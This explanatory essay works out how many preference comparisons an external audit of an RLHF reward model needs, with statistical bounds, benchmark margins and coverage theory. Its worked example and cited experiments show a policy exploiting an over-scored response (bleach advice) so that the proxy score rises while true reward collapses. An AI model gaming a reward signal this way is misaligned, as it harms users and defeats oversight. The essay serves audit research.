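# How much preference data an external audit of a reward model needs

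## What a reward model does and what an audit of one can measure

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Companies that build language models use reward models in training, adjusting the language model until its responses score well. Researchers call the whole procedure, from collecting human judgements to adjusting the language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works to the extent that the scores track what people want. If they partly track something else, such as length or a confident tone, training produces more of that too.

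In an external audit, someone outside the company checks those scores. The auditor collects comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them, and checks whether the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Raters cost money, so the auditor has to decide how many comparisons to collect, and also where the prompts and responses should come from. The right number of comparisons depends on what the audit has to certify. The reason lies in two formulas, one that connects human choices to scores and one that connects scores to the finished language model.

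### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual training sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. Then they show people pairs of the model's own responses and record which they prefer, because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. To make the reward model, developers typically replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single score.

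Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With r(a) for the score of response a, it reads:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers train the model to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If they train only the last layer, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists of internal features. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 features in each list for the language model LLaMA 7B.

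The formula uses only the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can distinguish two such functions. An auditor therefore cannot use raw scores to compare responses to different prompts, such as a 7 on a medical question and a 4 on a request for a poem.

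Comparisons show the size of the gap between two responses to one prompt only if raters sometimes err, and err in the way the audit assumes. If their errors exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the share who choose a over b determines how far a is ahead. A share of 73%, for example, means a lead of 1. If every rater always chose the better response, the comparisons would show only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove both statements for unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and warn that the information about size depends heavily on the exact form of the raters' errors.

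### From scores to a deployed model

Theorists describe a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training starts from a reference policy, π₀, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. Developers then look for the policy π with the largest value of

(expected score under π) − β × KL(π from π₀)

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses that π produces, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π₀'s. The number β sets the penalty for each nat. Developers penalize divergence partly because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those they trained it on, and partly to keep π's responses varied.

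The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A shift in the scores that depends only on the prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ambiguity that comparisons leave in the reward is therefore harmless at this step. A change of scale does matter, however. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying all scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different language models.

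An invented example illustrates both formulas. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the language model has three possible responses. A is short and correct, B is thorough and correct, and C is long and confident but recommends bleach, which ruins wool. The true reward, which raters' choices reflect, is 0 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of raters prefer B to A, 88% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. The reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1 but gives C a 3, perhaps because its training data contained very few answers like it. The reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%.

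At β = 1, multiplying 0.60 by 1, 0.39 by e and 0.01 by e³ (about 20) gives 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20. Dividing each by their sum gives the optimal probabilities in the third row.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
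| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.69 | 1.97 |

The mean score rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises a little and then collapses. The same can happen in real training runs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

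### Three things an audit can certify

The simplest quantity to measure is the agreement rate on an audit distribution, which is the auditor's chosen source of prompts and response pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) formally defines this as accuracy, the probability that the reward model and the true reward put the two responses in a pair from a test distribution in the same order. An auditor cannot see the true reward, so they measure agreement with raters' choices instead, which is lower than the accuracy.

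In the wool example, suppose the auditor draws pairs of responses from the reference policy and discards identical pairs. About 96% of the remaining pairs compare A with B, and the reward model orders those correctly, so its accuracy is about 96%. It agrees with individual raters only 70.5% of the time, because raters choose B over A 73% of the time. The true reward, used as a reward model, would agree with them 73.8% of the time. The flaw therefore lowers agreement by about three percentage points, although it can turn most of the model's answers into advice to bleach wool.

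A more demanding target is the value of one policy, which is the mean true reward of the deployed model's responses minus that of the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. Comparisons determine the true reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and the subtraction cancels that constant. In the table, the three optimised policies have values of +0.06, −0.02 and −1.06. An auditor can estimate this value without using the reward model by having raters compare responses from the two policies, although a win rate alone shows how often the deployed model is better and gives little information about how much better it is.

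The most ambitious target is a worst-case bound on how far true reward can fall below the reference policy's, across every policy that someone might train against the reward model. The auditor has to specify which policies the bound covers. In the wool example, there is no loss if β is always at least 2, but with no restriction on β the loss can approach 2.37, as the language model comes to give response C every time.

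Each of these can hold while another fails:

- A high agreement rate does not guarantee a good policy, because training can make common the very responses that hardly occurred in the audit pairs.
- A good value for the deployed policy does not vouch for its successor, because a lower β or a different starting model moves probability to responses that the audited policy seldom gives.
- A worst-case limit can fail when the agreement rate and the deployed policy's value both look fine, because one badly over-scored response is enough, however rare it is today.

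Lamparth and colleagues prove that a gap between agreement and value is possible. They study edits that developers make to a reward model to remove a bias, such as one towards long answers. They construct four situations with the same reward model, true reward, audit distribution and β, and vary only the reference policy. Every statistic that an auditor could compute on the audit distribution is identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true reward. Yet the edit succeeds in one situation and lowers the trained model's true reward in another. The construction is deliberately simple and doesn't show how common the gap is. But they also cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a public test of ranking accuracy, produced the weakest language model.

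*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test of whether some measure of failure is at or below zero. All three targets can be put in this form. The measure comes from an average for the agreement rate and policy value, but from a maximum for the worst-case limit, and a maximum is much harder to estimate from a sample. If the auditor presumes that the reward model complies and looks for evidence against it, a small audit will seldom find enough, and the model will tend to pass for lack of data. An auditor who wants to certify compliance has to presume failure and look for enough evidence in the labels to reject that presumption.

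### What the auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access covers some internal quantities, such as probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. Outside-the-box access covers other material, such as training data and documentation. An audit of a reward model involves at least three models, the reward model and two policies, and the company can give a different level of access to each.

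- With scores only, the auditor submits prompts and responses and reads the numbers. That is enough for an agreement rate on any pairs that the auditor can write or find.
- Samples from the reference and deployed policies allow a direct estimate of policy value. Together with scores they also allow best-of-N selection, in which the auditor draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, a cheap preview of what optimisation would do.
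- Probabilities show how far the deployed policy has moved and in which direction. If training reached the exact optimum and the auditor knows β, they even give back the differences in score. At β = 1 in the wool example, training multiplied C's probability by 10.8 and B's by 1.46. The ratio of those factors is 7.4, and its logarithm is 2, exactly C's lead over B in the reward model.
- Weights make it possible to search for over-scored responses with the help of gradients, and to train new policies against the reward model as a stress test.
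- Training data show which kinds of response the reward model has had comparisons for. They cannot settle how it behaves, since, as Cen and Alur stress, the same data can give rise to many different models.

Outside auditors seldom get past the first items on this list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts most third-party assessments at the level of public information and publicly accessible products, and a public product normally provides little beyond samples from the deployed policy. Auditors' time is also limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension of access and reports that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recruiting and instructing raters takes time, so such a short deadline also limits how many labels an auditor can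 collect.

People hold four views about how many comparisons an audit needs, and much of their disagreement comes from having different targets in mind. Those who think a few thousand are enough are talking about the agreement rate, which can be estimated like any proportion in a survey. The view that the number depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent what a given policy produces, is about policy value. Zhu and colleagues hold this view. The claim that no fixed set of comparisons is enough concerns the worst-case limit, or at least policies that nobody has trained yet, and the proof by Lamparth and colleagues is part of the argument for it. The view that access matters more than the number of labels, which Casper and colleagues hold about AI audits in general, is also mostly about the worst case, since it concerns failures that an auditor has to search for because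 samples rarely contain them. How much access helps still depends on the target. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran simulated audits and found that extra queries helped more than extra access when the auditor was estimating a difference between two averages, but extra access helped more when the auditor was trying to catch a developer who had swapped the model's answers.

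## The view that a few thousand comparisons are enough

A pollster can estimate how a country will vote by polling roughly two thousand randomly chosen people, and the estimate is almost as precise for a country of five hundred million voters as for one of five million. People who build reward-model benchmarks treat an audit the same way. The auditor draws comparisons at random and reports the agreement rate with a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and does not depend on the size of the reward model.

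Auditing a reward model with 70 billion parameters takes no more labels than auditing one with 1 billion, because the auditor estimates a single number however many parameters the developers had to fit. Size matters in training, because a large model can memorise quirks of the labels it learns from and then do worse on new ones, but it cannot have memorised labels created after its training ended.

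The approach also doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the auditor needs no access to the reward model beyond its scores. But the reward model has to stay fixed during the audit, and the comparisons have to be independent random draws from the audit distribution.

### How many labels a given precision takes

Let p be the true agreement rate and p̂ the share of agreements among n comparisons. The auditor wants p̂ to lie within ε of p, except with some small probability δ.

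Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of labels that is enough whatever p is. Count each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as 0. For any positive number λ, the chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most the average of exp(λ × (number of agreements − np)), divided by exp(λnε). Because the comparisons are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one for each comparison. A factor can be at most exp(λ²/8), since each outcome lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for falling short by ε, so the total is 2exp(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for n gives

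n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The normal approximation gives a smaller number. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), and in a large sample p̂ lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Hence, at 95% confidence,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε²

This is largest at p = 0.5, so an auditor who knows nothing about p can use that value.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Hoeffding | Normal, worst case | Normal, if p is 75% |
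|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 738 | 385 | 289 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 | 2,401 | 1,801 |
| ±1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 | 7,203 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels under either formula. Hoeffding's label counts are nearly twice the worst-case normal ones because his inequality is guaranteed to hold at every sample size, while the normal formula is only an approximation. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) compared Hoeffding's margin with measured ones by scoring 5,120 pairs from RewardBench with eight language models and redrawing the pairs many times to measure how much the agreement rate varied. Hoeffding's margin was 1.9 points, and the measured margins were between 1.2 and 1.3 points.

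To certify a reward model, an auditor needs only the lower end of the confidence interval. Suppose the model must agree with raters at least 70% of the time. The auditor presumes that it falls short, and certifies it only if the observed rate is at least 72%. Replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula gives 3,745 labels. A model with a true rate of 70% or less then has at most a 5% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 74% passes almost every time. A model with a true rate of 72% passes only about half the time, so developers need some margin above the required 70%.

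### What raises the number

A reward model's average accuracy can hide poor performance on one topic, such as medication, behind good performance on another, such as recipes. Suppose the auditor wants a margin of ±2 points in each of fifty topics. If each topic gets an independent 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 92%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of topics, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.001. Hoeffding's formula then gives 9,502 labels per topic, or about 475,000 in all. The normal approximation gives at most 6,768 per topic, or about 338,000 in all.

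The correction only doubles the labels per topic, because the sample size depends on δ only through a logarithm. The total is so large because each topic needs its own sample. Overlapping subgroups need fewer labels in total, since one question in Spanish about tax counts towards both Spanish and tax. A margin of ±5 points reduces the total to about 76,000. Rare subgroups need more labels. If a topic accounts for one prompt in 200, the auditor would have to label 1.9 million random comparisons to get 9,502 on that topic, unless the auditor can sample it directly.

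Very rare failures call for a different calculation. Ordinary disagreement with a rater won't do as the definition of failure, because in the wool example even the true reward would disagree with raters 26% of the time. A failure has to be something that a checker can establish, such as dangerous advice scored above safe advice. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n random draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

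n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To put the failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the auditor needs 2,995 draws without a failure, a calculation statisticians approximate with the rule of three. One failure raises the number to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. Hoeffding's formula gives 1.5 million because it allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, and an outcome that is almost always the same varies far less.

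Even a reward model whose true failure rate is below the limit will often fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 2,995 will contain no failures only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it will contain none 74% of the time.

Labels also carry less information when they come in clusters. Ten comparisons from one rater share that rater's tastes, and ten comparisons on one prompt share its difficulty. If every cluster contains m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster, the variance of the agreement rate grows by the factor

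design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by this factor gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. If an auditor hires 20 raters to label 500 comparisons each, and ρ is only 0.02, the design effect is still about 11. The 10,000 labels are as informative as about 910 independent ones, and the margin is 3.2 points instead of 1. If 5,000 raters labelled two comparisons each, with the same ρ, the design effect would be 1.02 and the auditor would lose almost no precision.

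Reusing the same comparisons is another problem. If developers try 100 reward models on a benchmark and submit the best one, its score is partly luck. A Bonferroni correction for the 100 candidates widens Hoeffding's margin on 1,865 comparisons from 3.1 to 4.7 points. The correction doesn't help if developers keep adjusting a model in response to its score, and Li notes that Hoeffding's inequality does not control for repeated selection on a benchmark. Fresh, private labels avoid the problem, as long as the auditor fixes their number in advance instead of stopping when the tally looks good.

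### How precise the public benchmarks are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model earns a point only if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing earns 25%. The formulas still apply because each outcome is a success or a failure, but the score is not an agreement rate on pairs.

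*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a right response with a subtly wrong one for each of 1,327 prompts from existing test sets. The same language model, GPT-4o, wrote most of the responses. Each response comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, even a leading reward model chose correctly only 46.6% of the time.

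*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, uses the largest human sample. It has 16,038 comparisons of responses from 20 models, made by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. A second part of the benchmark has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each.

Researchers still rely on these collections. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations, along with JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs that test factual and logical correctness. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The margins below come from the two formulas at 95% confidence, with each prompt counted as one independent observation, or each pair if the benchmark consists of single pairs.

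| Benchmark | Independent units | Normal, worst case | Hoeffding | Normal margin for one small part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 16,038 | ±0.8 | ±1.1 | ±1.9 (2,564 maths prompts) |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 2,555 | ±1.9 | ±2.7 | |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | ±2.3 | ±3.1 | ±9.7 (102 prompts with several right answers) |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | ±2.7 | ±3.7 | ±8.6 (129 chat prompts) |
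| JudgeBench | 620 | ±3.9 | ±5.5 | ±6.0 (270 pairs from one model) |

RM-Bench has 11,943 comparisons, nine for each of 1,327 prompts. If they were all independent, the normal margin would be ±0.9 percentage points. If outcomes for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5 and the margin is ±2.0 points. An auditor can avoid guessing ρ by averaging the nine outcomes for each prompt and treating the 1,327 averages as the data. Each average lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's margin of ±3.7 points holds however strongly the nine outcomes depend on each other.

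RewardBench 2 also loses some precision because its overall score is a plain average over six domains, so the domain with 102 prompts counts as much as the one with 495. This widens the worst-case margin of error, under a normal approximation, from 2.3 to 2.7 points. The best reward model in the published table scored 84.1 and the runner-up 82.1. If all six domain scores are treated as simple proportions, the leader's margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the order of those two could be due to chance.

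Two narrower benchmarks, *RMGAP* (2026) and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), also report pairwise accuracy. *RMGAP* tests reward models on preferences that vary between people, and *LegalRewardBench* tests them on legal answers. *LegalRewardBench* gives each pair to general language models twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and averages the results. This correctly counts each pair once, since a second reading of the same pair is not an independent comparison.

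Researchers who check a reward model for their own purposes often use far fewer pairs. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary and a public reward model on between 120 and 376 human comparisons per domain. In coding, the models agreed with people on 73.9% and 57.3% of 195 pairs, which is more than enough data to tell the two models apart. In the miscellaneous domain, the rates were 71.5% and 65.5% on 200 pairs, a difference of 12 pairs. Since both models scored the same pairs, only pairs that exactly one model got right affect the difference. It would be significant in a standard paired test only if there were at most 37 such pairs.

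Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model with a higher agreement rate produces a better language model. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different reward model's choices among 128,000 responses, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the votes better than any other measure they computed on those comparisons. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, which is a good reason to pay for subgroup data. This is the best evidence for this view, but it comes from only nine models, so the 95% interval around the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The language models also learned from a fixed set of responses, so they had little chance to discover new ones that the reward model over-scored.

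However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper behind the same benchmark, reports a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the language models trained with them. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results from best-of-N selection, but that in full training a high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different model family than the language model.

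### Reusing labels to test for weaknesses

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reuses a fixed set of labelled pairs by changing the text and keeping the label. If response B is better than response A, it should still be better after someone adds a typo to the question. One labelled pair can therefore serve in many tests, whereas testing fifty topics would need a separate sample for each.

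Five of the ten kinds of change affect the prompt: quotation marks added for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and random character errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms in place of key words, a longer version, a formatted version, a translation, and a longer, formatted translation.

The test measures the reward model's confidence in the right choice rather than counting reversals. This confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the model's two scores for the pair. A fall from 95% to 60% counts as damage even though the order stays the same. The drop for each pair is the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. The test statistic is t = d × √n, where n is the number of pairs.

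To test whether a drop could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues flip the sign of each pair's difference at random and recompute t, many times. If a change had no systematic effect, the flipped data should look much like the real data. When c of B random rounds give a t at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The method does not assume that the drops follow a bell curve, and the paper shows that they often don't. A reward model fails a scenario if the p-value is below the chosen level and d exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets.

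Each of the ten tests can raise a false alarm, so Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. In the ordinary procedure at a 5% level, the auditor sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.005, 0.010 and so on up to 0.050. The auditor then reports the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold, along with all smaller ones. The adapted version divides each threshold by an estimate of the probability that the change is harmless, so thresholds are looser for response changes than for prompt changes if real effects appear more common among response changes. With only ten tests at the 5% level, the proof behind this version gives a weak guarantee, because its bound on the share of false alarms is never below about 39%.

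In an audit of 26 reward models, 22 showed a significant drop in confidence on RM-Bench's chat prompts in at least one scenario, according to the results table, although the text reports 21 failures. Translation lowered confidence significantly in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and extra spaces around punctuation in only three. The largest effect of translation was 0.74. Drops were rare on maths and code and common on safety questions.

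Some of these drops may be justified, because the method works only if the original label is still correct after the change. One printed example of a longer version starts from a correct calculation that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday but ends with Wednesday as the answer. A reward model should lose confidence in that response. An auditor who uses this method should have people relabel a sample of the changed pairs.

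Zang and colleagues also tested whether a high risk score predicts problems when a reward model is used in training. With each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, they trained two language models, one on clean text and one on changed text. GPT-5 then compared the two on 100 prompts. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the win rate of the language model trained on changed text was −0.88. The change in plain accuracy was a weak predictor, with a correlation of −0.26. But choosing five models from each end inflates the −0.88. If the win rates separated the two groups perfectly and were random within each group, the correlation would still average −0.76.

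The method is better at finding weaknesses than at certifying that there are none, because it treats a change as harmless unless it detects a drop. With 129 pairs, the size of RM-Bench's chat set, a single uncorrected test detects a drop only if the effect is at least about 0.145. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had drops between 0.17 and 0.19 in four scenarios, and none was statistically significant. If there is no drop, an audit needs about 620 pairs per scenario for an 80% chance of certifying that any drop is smaller than 0.1, though the same 620 labels can be used for all ten scenarios.

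### What the result certifies

Suppose an auditor collects 4,612 independent comparisons and finds that the reward model agrees with the raters on 70.5% of them. The auditor can then state, at 95% confidence, that the agreement rate on the audit distribution is between 68.5% and 72.5%. The reward model would therefore agree with the rater about 70% of the time on new comparisons that used the same prompt source, response models, pairing method and rater pool.

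For Preference Proxy Evaluations, the population consists of questions that Chatbot Arena's visitors chose to ask, answers from those 20 models, and, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes, a single person's judgement on each pair. The population is harder to picture for RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, whose builders selected prompts, often produced the wrong answers deliberately, and discarded cases that failed their checks. Their margin of error applies to other prompts that the same people might have prepared in the same way, not to questions that users send.

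The agreement rate also does not show why the reward model agrees with people. On the hard prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations, the baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers the longer answer, agreed with people 59.8% of the time. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, agreed 59.3% of the time.

In the wool example, the reward model agrees with raters on 70.5% of pairs from the reference policy. It agrees on only 13% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.5, which recommends bleach more than half the time. More labels from the reference policy would only make the 70.5% estimate more precise.

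## The view that the number depends on coverage

To estimate a deployed policy's value, its gain in true reward over the reference policy, an auditor has to judge responses that may be rare in the labelled pairs. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning study the similar problem of how much one can learn about one policy from a fixed set of data that another policy produced. In their theorems, the number of labels needed depends on how well the data represent the policy being evaluated, so a thousand comparisons can be plenty for one policy and nearly useless for another.

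### How far off the estimated reward can be

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

The auditor knows the features φ, such as LLaMA 7B's 4,096, and has to estimate the weights θ. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater's choice between responses a and b depends only on the difference z = φ(a) − φ(b). The auditor's choice of pairs enters the theory through the data covariance:

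Σ = average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons

Σ gives the average squared difference between the two responses in a pair along any direction in feature space. If paired responses differ a lot in quality but hardly at all in length, Σ is large along quality and small along length.

Let θ̂ be the weights that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

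√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where C is a universal constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated score gaps over the labelled pairs themselves. An error along a direction in which the pairs never differ adds nothing to it, so the bound can hold while the estimated weight on length is badly wrong. (Where Σ has such directions, the full version adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ and a term λB² under the root, B being a limit on the size of θ.)

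The proof bounds the distance between θ̂ and the true weights θ by dividing the log-likelihood's slope at θ by its curvature. The slope would be zero with unlimited data, but with n labels it is of order √(d/n) because the raters' errors only partly cancel. The curvature measures how quickly the log-likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best values.

The number γ is the smallest curvature that a pair can contribute:

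γ = 1 / (2 + e^M + e^(−M))

Here M is the largest possible score gap between two responses, and γ equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater picks the better response when the gap is M. An auditor learns most about the size of a gap when raters split almost evenly, and very little when they nearly always pick the same response. If all responses are equally good, 1/γ² is 16. The published bound sets M to LB, where L limits the size of the feature list, so no score exceeds LB in size. With LB = 1, 1/γ² is about 26, and with LB = 5 it is about 22,600. But the proof needs M = 2LB, since scores of LB and −LB are 2LB apart, and this raises the two figures to 91 and about 490 million.

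Some of that label requirement comes from worst-case reasoning. In a large sample, the variance of the estimate grows at most in proportion to 1/γ, which is 5 for a gap of 1 and 150 for a gap of 5. But the growth is still exponential in the gap, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) calls a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model. Raters pick the better response 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6, and telling those two rates apart takes more than a thousand labels on one pair. An auditor can avoid most of this extra labeling by pairing responses with similar rewards.

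Rankings add less to an audit's data than the number of pairs in them suggests. A rater who ranks four responses settles six pairs, but in the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for rankings split into pairs, n is the number of rankings, not pairs. They also show that in large samples, fitting the model to whole rankings gives more precise weights than splitting them into pairs.

### From the error to a guarantee about a policy

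Turning an error in weights into a guarantee about a policy takes three steps.

1. The auditor collects every θ that lies within the error bound of θ̂. This confidence set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. It is narrow along directions in which the pairs often differ and long along directions in which they seldom do.
2. For a policy π, the auditor averages the features of its responses over the prompts, which gives φ̄(π), and subtracts a fixed vector v. Under weights θ, the policy is worth θ · (φ̄(π) − v).
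3. The auditor looks for the weights in the confidence set that make this number smallest. With f for the radius of the set and u for φ̄(π) − v, the answer is

pessimistic bound = θ̂ · u − f × √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)

The first term is the estimated value. The second is a penalty, in which the square root is the coverage coefficient. This coefficient is large when the policy has moved in directions that the comparisons barely cover.

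The vector v is included because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second feature, so without v the coefficient for the first response is infinite. With v set to the second response's features, it is at most 1. The theorem holds for any v, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

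For an audit, the natural choice of v is the mean feature vector of the reference policy. The pessimistic bound is then a lower limit on the gain over the reference policy, which is the value the auditor wants. This applies the theorem to auditing, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the bound to train a policy, choosing the one whose pessimistic bound is highest.

### An example with quality and length

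Suppose that reward depends on two features, quality and length. The comparisons have a variance of 1 along quality and 0.01 along length, and the two are uncorrelated. Rewards are close enough that raters split almost evenly, which makes p(1 − p) about 1/4. If a policy's mean quality is q above the reference policy's and its mean length is l above, the variance of its estimated gain is

(4/n) × (q²/1 + l²/0.01)

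A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 standard deviations. Setting it to 0.1 and solving for n gives about 1,082 × (q² + 100 l²).

| Shift in quality | Shift in length | Coverage coefficient | Labels for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,350 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | 108,500 |

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labels and estimates a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0 on length. The estimated gain is 0.2 for all three policies. The lower limit is 0.15 for the policy that did not get longer, which is enough to certify an improvement. For the policy in the last row, it is −0.84. Its extra length may do no harm, but the standard error of the length weight is 0.63, so the auditor cannot rule out that raters strongly dislike long answers.

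Collecting more labels of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. Zhu and colleagues point out that a researcher can also use their bound to choose which pairs to label next, namely those whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. If half of the auditor's pairs had equal quality and differed by 1 in length, the last policy would require about 2,700 labels instead of 108,500. The auditor could also have raters compare the deployed policy's own responses with the reference policy's, which requires no features.

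### Labels that never help

Without the penalty, an estimate can stay misleading however many comparisons it uses. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses to one prompt and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and response 2 with response 3 in the other one. Response 2 is clearly worse than response 3, but the rater still has a 27% chance of picking it. If that happens, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive, and responses 1 and 2 look better than responses 3 and 4. A policy that follows the estimate then gives response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in reward compared with response 4.

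Under the theorem, the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The written proof covers only n above 500, but a direct calculation gives a loss of at least about 0.26 at every sample size. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 make the estimate of the second weight more precise but don't improve the estimate of the first.

The pessimistic bound handles this case correctly. Response 2 differs from response 3, the point of comparison, along the first feature, where the data have variance 1/n, so the coverage coefficient is √n. The penalty is this coefficient times the radius of the confidence set, which shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty does not shrink as n grows. Response 4 differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so the auditor has n − 1 labels relevant to response 4 even though no rater saw it.

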